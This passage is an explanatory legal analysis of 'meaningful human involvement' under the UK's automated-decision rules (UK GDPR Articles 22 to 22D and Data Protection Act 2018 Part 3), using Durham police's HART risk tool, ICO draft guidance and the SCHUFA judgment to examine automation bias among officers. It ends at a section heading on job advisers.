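# Meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the UK GDPR and officers' uneven use of algorithmic tools

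## Officers, algorithmic advice and the rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, governed decisions made about people by computer without real human involvement. Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision counts as automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That phrase is hard to apply to public officers, such as custody officers, visa caseworkers and probation officers, who take the formal decision themselves with a score or recommendation on the screen. Some of them accept the advice without checking it, and others dismiss it without looking at it.

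### A risk forecast in the custody suite

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, gave its custody officers advice of this kind between 2016 and 2021. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) drew mainly on a suspect's offending history to forecast their behaviour over the next two years. It rated suspects high risk if they were likely to commit a serious new offence such as murder or robbery, moderate risk if they were likely to commit only a non-serious one, and low risk if they were unlikely to commit any. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that aims to reduce reoffending without taking the case to court (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*).

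When HART placed a man arrested for theft at moderate risk, the custody officer could send the case towards prosecution or offer him Checkpoint. HART was a decision-support tool, software that gives an officer a score, match or recommendation and leaves the formal decision to the officer. The University of Cambridge, whose criminologists developed it, stressed in *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* (2018) that the forecast was for guidance only. It is less clear how much choice the officer had in practice. Oswald and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the tool or for the force, wrote that the model would not narrow the officer's options. But Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, reported in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that suspects whom HART rated high risk were not eligible for diversion.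 If Fair Trials is right, the forecast had removed one of the officer's two options for those suspects before the officer considered the case.

The man at moderate risk is the simpler case. As Oswald and colleagues noted, HART used no data from other police forces or from national police databases, so the officer might know of something the model had missed, such as a recent violent conviction in another part of the country. An officer who sees that conviction but gives it no weight, and offers Checkpoint because HART forecast moderate risk, shows automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount correct information that contradicts it. A colleague who thinks computers don't belong in a custody suite, and sends the case to prosecution without reading the forecast, makes the opposite mistake of reflexive rejection, which is dismissing a tool's advice without examining it.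 Psychologists study a related tendency called algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person.

Neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the tool is a fault in itself. An officer who reads the forecast and checks it against the national records has done what the system's designers hoped for, whether the officer then follows its recommendation or overrides it.

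### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias and reflexive rejection are habits of mind that researchers can't observe directly, so experimenters count errors instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experimental papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They link over-reliance to complacency and automation bias, and under-reliance to algorithm aversion and people's confidence that they can manage alone. Expressed as rates, over-reliance is the share of incorrect advice a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice they reject.

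Over-reliance is measured as a share of the tool's wrong recommendations and under-reliance as a share of its right ones, so the same officer can have low rates of both or high rates of both. If a tool is right in 75 of 100 cases, and an officer follows 15 of the 25 wrong recommendations and rejects 25 of the 75 right ones, over-reliance is 60% and under-reliance is a third. The officer has followed the tool in 65 of the 100 cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how many errors of either kind the officer made.

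A rise in agreement with the tool is just as hard to interpret. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right three times out of four. Some participants could see whether the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the system's advice more often, although the advice was no more likely to be correct.

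Pricing cars in an online experiment is very different from deciding whether to prosecute, but a single officer could easily make both errors. Suppose a custody officer already believes that anyone with a long record is dangerous. For such suspects, the officer would accept every "high" forecast, including the mistaken ones, and reject every "moderate" forecast, including the sound ones. Following advice only when it fits one's existing beliefs is called selective adherence.

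*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the errors more narrowly. It limits over-reliance to cases in which a person first answered correctly and then switched to match wrong advice. The corresponding error is keeping an initial wrong answer despite correct advice. These definitions usefully separate the influence of the advice from coincidence, since an officer who would have made the same mistake alone has not relied on the advice. They also require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which an ordinary case file may not contain.

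Risk forecasts are harder to check than car prices because nobody knows on the night of the arrest whether "moderate" is right, and the officer's choice can affect whether it turns out to be. Durham hoped that Checkpoint would turn moderate-risk suspects into low-risk ones. If a man completes the programme and stays out of trouble, the forecast may have been wrong or the programme may have worked.

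### What Article 22 did and what replaced it

The data protection test concerns how much a human contributed to the decision, and accuracy plays no part in it. *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, from the law firm Fieldfisher, reproduces the original text of Article 22, which gave a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal effects or affected the person to a similar degree. The rule covered profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour, health, reliability or other personal traits.

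The rule had three exceptions. An organisation could take such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law required or authorised it and laid down suitable safeguards, or if the person had given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation also had to let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Data Protection Act 2018 contained separate safeguards for decisions required or authorised by law. Automated decisions based on special category data were allowed only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Such data includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and biometric data that identifies someone.

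The original UK article did not define "solely". The EU article has the same wording on this point, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, criticises it because the level of human involvement it demands is unclear and an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made the decision. The paper also faults the article for overlooking automation bias. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found default prohibitions much like the British one in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa.

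Parliament rewrote the rule in section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Organisations may generally take significant decisions by solely automated means if they tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

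A version of the old ban survives for special category data. An organisation may automate a significant decision based even partly on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A disability benefit claim that depends on medical evidence therefore falls under the restriction, while an application for a resident's parking permit normally doesn't. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its evidence to Parliament that the change removed the existing right for every decision outside this category. That is nearly accurate, but organisations also may not make solely automated significant decisions by relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance,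 such as crime prevention.

The new rules apply only to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards, according to the explanatory note to the Commencement No. 6 Regulations of January 2026, which brought section 80 into force. A person who challenges an automated refusal from January 2026 still argues under the old Article 22.

### Involvement in the decision and intervention afterwards

The scheme distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while someone is making the decision. If it is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated and Articles 22A to 22D don't apply, however serious its effects. Human intervention is a later remedy. A person who has received a solely automated significant decision can ask for a human to review it, with a real possibility that the reviewer will change it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection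 regulator, warns against confusing the two in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). In the ICO's view, the organisation must act on a request for review within one month, or three if the case is complex. Spot checks by staff don't count as intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to score claims and an official signs each refusal. If the official examines the claim and has the authority to reach a different result, two of the things the ICO looks for, the claimant has no right to human intervention under Article 22C and must use whatever ordinary appeal exists. If the official signs whatever the software produces, the refusal is solely automated and the claimant should have received all the safeguards. But an office that believes its officials are deciding has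 no reason to provide those safeguards.

In the ICO's study of recruitment software, many employers described their tools as decision-support, but the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Recruiters work under different pressures from visa or benefits officials, so the finding is no basis for estimating how often this happens in the public sector. But it does show that an organisation's own description of a tool is poor evidence of how its staff use it.

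Classifying a decision as automated also has different consequences now. Before February 2026, a decision that an officer signed without meaningful involvement could be unlawful outright unless one of the three exceptions covered it. The law now usually permits this type of decision, and the breach lies in the missing safeguards. Neither version of the rule covers an officer who reflexively rejects the software's advice and decides alone, because that officer has plainly taken the decision, however carelessly.

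### Which statute governs which officer

Article 22 never covered most police use of risk scores, and neither do the provisions that replaced it. This limit comes from EU law. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021) explains that the GDPR largely doesn't apply to policing in the EU, where a separate directive for police and criminal justice authorities contains its own article on automated decisions. The United Kingdom implemented that directive through Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and made separate rules for the intelligence services in Part 4.

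Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies to an officer's use of data on two conditions. Under sections 29 and 30, the organisation must be a "competent authority", either because Schedule 7 lists it or because it has statutory functions for law enforcement purposes. The ICO's *Scope and key definitions* explains that it must also be using the data for those purposes, which are broadly the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime and the carrying out of sentences. A police force therefore works under two regimes, with Part 3 covering footage from an officer's body-worn camera at a crime scene and the UK GDPR covering the force's personnel files.

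Immigration work also falls under different rules depending on its purpose. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists visas, permits, benefits and housing support among the significant decisions that the UK GDPR covers. An immigration officer who investigates a smuggling offence is doing law enforcement, so Part 3 governs the data in that investigation.

| Regime | Typical officers and decisions | Provisions since 5 February 2026 | When a decision counts as automated |
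|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Visa caseworkers, benefits officials, council housing staff | Articles 22A to 22D | There is no meaningful human involvement |
| Part 3, Data Protection Act 2018 | Police and other competent authorities acting for law enforcement purposes | Sections 50A to 50D | There is no meaningful human involvement |
| Part 4, Data Protection Act 2018 | Intelligence services | Sections 96 and 97, as amended | No human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision |

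The test for the intelligence services is by far the loosest. A decision falls outside the rule if the official has an opportunity to reject the advice, even if the official never uses it. Under the other two regimes, an unused opportunity wouldn't be enough on its own, because the involvement has to be meaningful.

Writing about algorithms in criminal justice sometimes confuses the UK GDPR with Part 3 of the 2018 Act. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, places "risk of reoffending predictions" among the automated decisions that Article 22C of the UK GDPR permits with safeguards. When a police force makes such a prediction for law enforcement purposes, section 50C of the 2018 Act applies instead. Section 50C lists the same safeguards, but the error matters because Part 3 differs in other ways that affect suspects.

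One difference is that sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 cover only decisions that affect the person adversely. Granting a visa and refusing one are both significant decisions under the UK GDPR, whereas a police decision that only benefits the suspect falls outside these sections. Another difference is the exemption in section 50C, which lets the police leave out the safeguards where this is necessary for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn of any of this, and the only remaining protection is the care the officer takes in reconsidering the decision.

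Before February 2026, police were under a stricter rule. The old sections 49 and 50 barred a force from taking a significant decision by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from that period, described such decisions as rare in law enforcement and unlikely to raise many operational problems. That assessment depends on the assumption that officers who signed off on a tool's output were really making the decision.

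Section 49 of the 2018 Act applied to the custody officer in Durham once the Act was in force, and section 50A would apply today. A decision to prosecute the man on the forecast alone would probably count as a solely automated decision with an adverse effect, so he would be entitled to an explanation and a human review unless the exemption applied. If the officer had reached the same decision after weighing the forecast against the rest of the file, section 50C would not entitle the man to either.

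## What the statute and the regulator require of the human

Parliament did not define "meaningful human involvement", although the phrase now determines whether a claimant or suspect has any rights under the rules on automated decisions. The statute gives one factor to consider and lets ministers decide whether particular types of case meet the test. The ICO published fuller criteria in draft guidance on 31 March 2026, but in mid-November it still described its guidance as forthcoming.

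### The wording of Article 22A

Article 22A(1) of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted, requires human involvement "in the taking of the decision", so it has to happen while someone is deciding about a particular person. In its draft, the ICO concludes that designing or building a system doesn't count, because that work happens long before the system produces any decision. Typing in the data doesn't count either if the software then decides.

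"Involvement" is a fairly weak word, since people can be involved in decisions they don't control. The ICO reads it more strictly and describes solely automated decisions as those made without real human control over the result. A court might accept that reading, but the Act doesn't require it to.

Parliament specified only one factor for deciding whether human involvement is meaningful. Under Article 22A(2), anyone making that assessment, including organisations, the regulator and judges, must consider how heavily the decision relies on profiling, along with anything else relevant. The Act sets no threshold and doesn't say whether reliance on profiling counts for or against meaningful involvement. The natural reading is that heavy reliance counts against it. The ICO supports this reading because profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result.

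HART's forecasts were entirely profiling, so a custody officer who relied heavily on one would have more to prove than a council clerk who confirmed an automated address check. But the factor is an imperfect guide to how carefully someone worked. A young man on his first arrest may have almost no record, so an officer could read everything in the file and still base the decision mainly on the forecast. Another officer could give the forecast hardly any weight and barely look at the file either.

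### The safeguards and the minister's power

Article 22C requires four safeguards: information, representations, human intervention and a means of contesting the decision. It sets no deadline for any of them and no standard for how fully the organisation must explain itself. The organisation that made the decision also provides the human intervention, so if a benefits office refuses a claim, for example, nobody outside that office has to look at it.

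Article 22D lets the Secretary of State fill some of these gaps through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can require further safeguards, add detail to the existing four, or declare that a particular measure is insufficient. They can't amend Article 22C itself.

Ministers have more discretion over the definition, because they can declare that the human involvement in a given type of case is or is not meaningful. A minister could declare that approving a batch of refusals without opening the files is not meaningful involvement, or that a trained caseworker's signature always is. The second declaration would leave the list of safeguards unchanged, but claimants whose refusals a caseworker had signed would no longer be entitled to them.

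The regulations on AI that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code of practice. They do not use the power in Article 22D. Regulations under that article need Parliament's approval, whereas the UK Parliament (2026) lists these under the negative procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament annuls them. In its draft account of meaningful involvement, the ICO relies on the Act alone and cites no regulations that define the term.

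### The parallel rules for police and intelligence services

Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 repeat most of this wording for the police, including the duty to consider profiling. They give the minister more power, because regulations under section 50D can amend the definition in section 50A, while Article 22D does not allow regulations to amend Article 22A.

Section 50B covers sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a suspect. A force may take a significant decision based on such data by solely automated means only if the suspect has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if the law requires or authorises the decision. This could affect facial recognition. If an officer arrested someone because of a match without examining it, and no law authorised a decision taken that way, the decision would be unlawful even if the force applied the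 four safeguards afterwards.

The exemption in section 50C, under which a force can withhold the safeguards and reconsider the decision afterwards, applies only where one of five reasons makes it necessary:

- avoiding obstruction of an inquiry or investigation
- avoiding prejudice to the prevention or prosecution of crime
- public security
- national security
- the rights and freedoms of other people

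The reconsideration must also have meaningful human involvement, so the undefined phrase determines both whether the original decision was automated and, later, whether the force has made up for withholding the safeguards. Section 50C doesn't require a different officer or any information beyond what the first decision was based on, but the duty to consider profiling applies again. An officer who looked at the same forecast the next morning and reached the same conclusion might or might not satisfy the section, depending on what "meaningful" means.

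Section 96(4) sets a looser but much clearer test for the intelligence services. The test depends on whether the process generally gives a human the opportunity to intervene, whatever an official did in a particular case, and section 96 imposes no duty to consider profiling. Almost nobody would find this test hard to apply, but it protects people only against systems that give a human no opportunity to intervene.

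### From the European guidelines to the ICO's draft

Regulators used the word "meaningful" long before Parliament put it in the statute. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection regulators that then included the ICO, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The Working Party wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person responsible needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data.

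The Working Party also warned organisations against inventing human involvement to avoid Article 22. Decisions still counted as solely automated if staff routinely applied computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the outcome. It expected organisations assessing a system's risks to record how far humans were involved and at what stage. These guidelines interpreted the original Article 22 and are no longer binding in the UK.

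The ICO's draft keeps the Working Party's main ideas and adds detail. For involvement to be meaningful, it says, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

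The reviewer should apply these criteria, which the ICO calls non-exhaustive, every time they decide about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human was involved.

The ICO's guidance uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The draft uses "must" for three points: the involvement has to be active, it has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation has to consider the role of profiling. The five criteria and the record carry less weight, because the draft says only that an organisation "should" meet them. A benefits office that trained its officials badly would fall short of the ICO's expectations, but that alone would not make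 all their decisions solely automated.

The draft isn't final either. A public consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO's consultation notice (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), expected the final version that summer, while the ICO's timetable scheduled it for winter 2026. By 13 November, a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026*. The regulator's report on online advertising published that day, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

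The statutory code will carry more weight than the guidance. Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when it enforces the law. The code will cover police decisions as well as those under the UK GDPR, because the regulations of May 2026 define automated decision-making by reference to both Article 22C and section 50C. Arnold & Porter doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027. This autumn the ICO was still gathering material for it through a call for evidence on AI agents, which Rijo reported ran until 20 November.

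### Applying the draft to the custody officer

The published draft interprets the UK GDPR, but a custody officer's decision about a suspect falls under Part 3 of the 2018 Act. Section 50A of that Act uses the same words as Article 22A, so the draft's criteria are still the best available guide to what the officer would have to do today. The ICO planned separate guidance on Part 3 but chose to consult only selected organisations about it.

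The table applies the draft to two officers who both offer Checkpoint to a man with a moderate forecast. One weighs the forecast against the rest of the file, and the other accepts it without checking anything.

| What the ICO expects | Officer who weighs the forecast | Officer who accepts it unchecked | Where the answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at a point where it can affect the outcome | Yes | Right moment, but no real review | How much reading amounts to a review |
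| Ability to influence the outcome | Yes | Yes, though unused | Whether this also holds for high forecasts |
| Discretion and authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes, though unused | Whether force policy limits the choice |
| Training in the tool's logic, limits and risks | Depends on the force | Depends on the force | How deep the understanding must go |
| Regard to the relevant data | Yes | No | Whether this includes data the tool never had |
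| A check in every case | Yes, in this case | No | Whether a brief look is a check |
| A record of the involvement | Depends on the force | Depends on the force | Whether a ticked box is enough |

An officer who checks nothing can still meet three of the five main criteria, because the ability to influence the outcome, the authority to change it and the training come with the officer's post and preparation. A force can prove these three with a policy document and a training log. The other two, review and regard for the data, depend on what the officer does with the case. They are much harder to prove, because an officer who reads the file carefully and one who doesn't may leave identical paperwork.

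If Durham excluded every suspect forecast as high risk from Checkpoint, as Fair Trials reported, the custody officer had no authority to offer it to them. The exclusion might then be a decision in its own right, made without human involvement. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as an outcome of analysis that may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. It makes an exception for software that only applies a rule that a human has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards.

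Durham's policy contained such a rule, but the rating that triggered it was the model's evaluation of the suspect. That looks more like the ICO's example of a lettings platform that scores would-be tenants and rejects some of them. On this view, which resembles the EU Court of Justice's treatment of credit scores in the SCHUFA case, the officer's careful work afterwards would come too late to make the exclusion a human decision.

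It is also somewhat unclear which data the officer must consider. The Working Party expected reviewers to consider all the relevant data, while the ICO refers to the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based", which is arguably narrower. The man's violent conviction in another part of the country was not among the data behind HART's forecast. An officer who ignored it would clearly have fallen short of the Working Party's standard, but could argue under the ICO's wording that the decision was based on the Durham record, which they had read. It would be odd if the ICO intended this, because a reviewer who sees only the data the tool used can't catch errors caused by missing data.

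An officer could easily know that HART did not use other forces' records without knowing how it weighed the records it did use. The ICO expects an understanding of the system's "logic", but even a specialist may be unable to explain why a statistical model gave one suspect a particular rating. If the training criterion requires such an explanation, hardly any custody officer would meet it. A short course might be enough if the criterion requires only a general idea of what the tool does well and badly.

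The criteria apply case by case, so a force can't give a tool a single classification that covers every use. Two officers could make adverse decisions using the same forecast on the same night, and one decision could count as human while the other counted as solely automated. Only the suspect in the second case would be entitled to the safeguards, and he would have no obvious way of finding out. The force may not know either if its records show only who signed the decision.

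### Time, overrides and independent reasoning

The ICO's draft sets no minimum time per case, no expected rate of overrides, and no test of whether the officer reasoned independently. Any of these would give a court or an inspector something to measure.

There are good reasons to be wary of a statutory minimum review time and a target override rate. A caseworker may need only a minute to confirm that an applicant is too young for a benefit, while an hour might not be enough to review a complicated asylum history. Override rates are ambiguous too, because officers who never depart from a tool may be approving its output unread, or the tool may be right nearly every time. Officers could also easily meet a target by overriding a few cases at random, which would add reflexive rejection without reducing automation bias. Both figures are more useful as warning signs. For example, a manager whose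 team approves 300 refusals in an hour can see that something is wrong, even without a statutory minimum.

Independent reasoning is closer to what the law is meant to protect, but it is harder to observe. The ICO's draft comes closest to it where it gives the purpose of the review as having an "actual impact on the outcome". Read literally, this would mean that an officer who carefully checked a forecast and agreed with it was not meaningfully involved, since the result would have been the same without them.

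The ICO's term "actual impact" must mean that the review could have changed the result, not that it did. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this review as meaningful even though the manager agrees with the system.

That example is less helpful for harder cases. The manager is checking a fact, the employee's arrival time, and can see directly whether the system is right. A custody officer reading a forecast of the next two years has no equivalent way to check it. The ICO also does not say what the manager's review consisted of, or how anyone would distinguish it from a glance at the screen. Dutch judges had to decide a similar question when drivers challenged Uber over decisions that the company said its staff had reviewed.

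### The ICO's evidence of uneven oversight

In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), published alongside the guidance, the ICO says that organisations remain unsure how the rules apply and that levels of human oversight vary widely. The assessment's main figures come from a government survey of organisations that had adopted AI. Of these, 84% said they checked the system's outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight at all. If the 67% are part of the 84%, about one adopter in six checks outputs, but not significantly.

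These figures provide little information about officers. The ICO notes that not all AI use involves automated decisions. The answers are also self-reported, and an organisation that tests a sample of outputs every month could truthfully say that it checks them. Under the ICO's draft, this testing would not count as meaningful involvement in the decisions outside the sample.

The same weakness affects the finding that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes the low figure partly to organisations classifying many systems as analytics or decision support because they keep some human involvement. But a decision still counts as solely automated if that involvement isn't meaningful. For its recruitment study, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's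 warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment employers*. Arnold & Porter report that several were unaware, or didn't acknowledge, that they were probably making solely automated decisions. If employers misclassify their systems, a survey that relies on their answers will undercount automated decisions.

The ICO cites an independent count of at least 55 automated tools in public bodies in November 2025. Ten of them made decisions affecting people's legal rights, entitlements or similarly important interests. The government's register listed more than 100 algorithmic systems by then, including tools that score Universal Credit claims for risk, but it typically doesn't show how many people each one affects. The ICO concludes that the total number of people affected is probably in the millions. Neither list records how long officials look at a case or how often they disagree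 with the tool.

The ICO treats legal uncertainty as part of the problem and expects clearer guidance to make practice more consistent. That is plausible, but its survey figures don't establish it, because they don't show whether the organisations that understood the law least also did the least checking. Differences in staffing, workload or the quality of the tools could produce the same variation. The ICO rates the likely reduction in harm from automated decisions as only weakly attributable to the guidance, because how organisations apply the law matters most.

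### The dispute over a statutory definition

Presenting the Bill, a government minister also said that the old Article 22 was unclear, that organisations lacked confidence about when they could automate, and that this led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement" (*Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*, republished by Parallel Parliament). The minister argued that the Bill would fix the problem because involvement that wasn't meaningful would no longer count.

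This explanation concerns organisations' incentives more than officers' habits. Under the old rule, a nominal human reviewer could turn a prohibited decision into a permitted one, so a cautious organisation had a reason to add a signature. The new rule weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, since most solely automated decisions are now lawful with safeguards. A signature that counts as meaningful still spares the organisation from providing those safeguards, and for special category data it can still determine whether the decision is lawful. The explanation also can't account for why two officers in the same custody suite treat the same forecast differently.

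Critics objected that the new wording left the main question to ministers. The same argument had arisen over an earlier bill that also used the phrase "no meaningful human involvement". In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, one speaker complained that the Secretary of State could change what fell within the definition. The speaker said the lack of detail worried the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. When the power reappeared in the 2025 Act, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called the clause one of the more controversial parts of the Bill. He raised automation bias and the competence and authority of reviewers.

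In the ICO's research, around half of the organisations using automated decision-making named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge. The ICO also cites a survey in which 37% of UK business leaders had no plans to bring AI into their workplaces, largely because of unclear regulation. Longer guidance may not satisfy businesses. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the draft guidance as relatively dense, with many scenarios and decision points to work through.

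The main argument for flexibility is that "meaningful human involvement" has to cover many kinds of decision. A definition strict enough for a prosecution could be far too burdensome for a parking permit. A detailed list in an Act would also become outdated as the tools changed, and organisations could satisfy it on paper, much as a police force can prove that an officer had authority without proving that the officer used it. The ICO says it wants technology-neutral rules that can adapt to new uses.

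Those who want certainty can answer that flexibility mainly benefits whoever applies the standard. A suspect or claimant who can't tell what "meaningful" requires can't easily challenge its absence, and a power to redefine the term could lower protection as well as raise it. Some campaigners therefore asked for a compromise in which ministers would keep the power, but the Act would set minimum requirements that regulations couldn't remove. The reviewer would need competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an understanding of the data. This would have stopped a minister from treating an untrained clerk's signature as meaningful involvement. Because Parliament can define authority and training far more easily than attention, it would have done less about an officer who met every requirement but didn't read the file.

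The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, instead recommended extending the rights in Article 22 to partly automated decisions, in a briefing for MPs (delli Santi, 2025, *Briefing*). The man in the custody suite would then have the same rights whether the officer had studied the forecast or merely accepted it, and nobody would need to establish which had happened. The drawback is that safeguards would apply to many more decisions, including those that officers had taken with care. Lawmakers would also have to decide how large a part software must play in a decision for the rights to apply.

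Parliament kept the narrower scheme, although some MPs pressed for wider protection until the Bill's final stages. In June 2025 the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins warned that limiting the stronger safeguards to certain categories of data could leave many significant decisions without meaningful human review (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*).

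In its impact assessment, the ICO considered setting a more precise standard by describing the stages of automation and saying which of them included meaningful human involvement. It rated this option green for public confidence, risk and impact, and red only for deliverability. But the option also included a wide review of technical measures, and the ICO's objections about cost, delay and the burden on small organisations were mostly to that review. It gave no separate reason why the stages themselves would be unworkable, and it left further refinement to the statutory code.

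A new statute could change these requirements. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and urged the government to introduce a dedicated AI Bill with a new regulator (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). No such bill had appeared by early November, according to Privacy Laws & Business.

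## Rulings on human review that existed only in name

European courts and regulators have decided several times whether a human really took a decision that an organisation described as human. Most of these disputes concern lenders, ride-hailing companies and employers. The case most similar to that of an officer who sees an algorithmic score on a screen is Austrian and concerns job-centre advisers. Most of the rulings apply Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, whose central phrase, "based solely on automated processing", was also in the UK version until 5 February 2026.

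### The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

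The court rejected this argument, which is similar to how public bodies describe their decision-support tools. The judges read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. They found the effects significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

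The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court also held that Article 22 applies as a prohibition whether or not the person invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful in the EU unless one of the article's exceptions covers it.

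The judgment contains almost no evidence about human reviewers. The court examined whether the score was automated but made no findings about how bank staff handled applications. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use the scores. A lender that could prove its staff often approved people with poor scores would have a good argument that the ruling didn't cover it.

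Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the court, had paid more attention to the lender's role. According to Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024), he thought the score tended to predetermine the lender's decision, making it a formality. In his view, SCHUFA already affected the applicant when it assessed her creditworthiness, because the lender merely applied that assessment.

### An officer who nearly always follows the score

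A court applying this reasoning to a custody officer would have to look at how the officer responds to adverse forecasts. The finding about German banks concerned only low scores, and how often the banks lent to people with good scores made no difference. Suppose an officer sees 200 forecasts in a year, of which 40 are high. The officer sends 38 of those 40 suspects towards prosecution but follows only half of the other 160 forecasts. The overall rate of agreement is 59%, which looks like independent judgement. For suspects with a high forecast it is 95%, close to "almost all cases".

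It is harder to say whether this officer draws strongly on the forecast. The officer might be copying it, or might read every file and usually reach the same conclusion because the tool is usually right. The words "draws strongly" suggest that the score has to influence the decision, but the court inferred that influence from the rate of refusals. If a high rate were enough, the law would treat careful and careless officers alike, and every high forecast would count as an automated decision whatever the officer did next.

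The ruling may not reach this far. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a police force that runs its own tool can explain the forecast if the officer's decision counts as automated. The information gap that troubled the judges would be much smaller. The ruling also interprets the GDPR, so a police force in the EU could argue that it doesn't apply to the separate directive on law enforcement.

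Some regulators have nevertheless taken a broad view. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information issued a press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), calling the ruling groundbreaking for AI-based decisions in general and warning that automated decisions must not play a decisive role. Enforcement has so far stayed closer to the facts of the Schufa case. In September 2025 the Austrian regulator barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

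### Job advisers and other public officials

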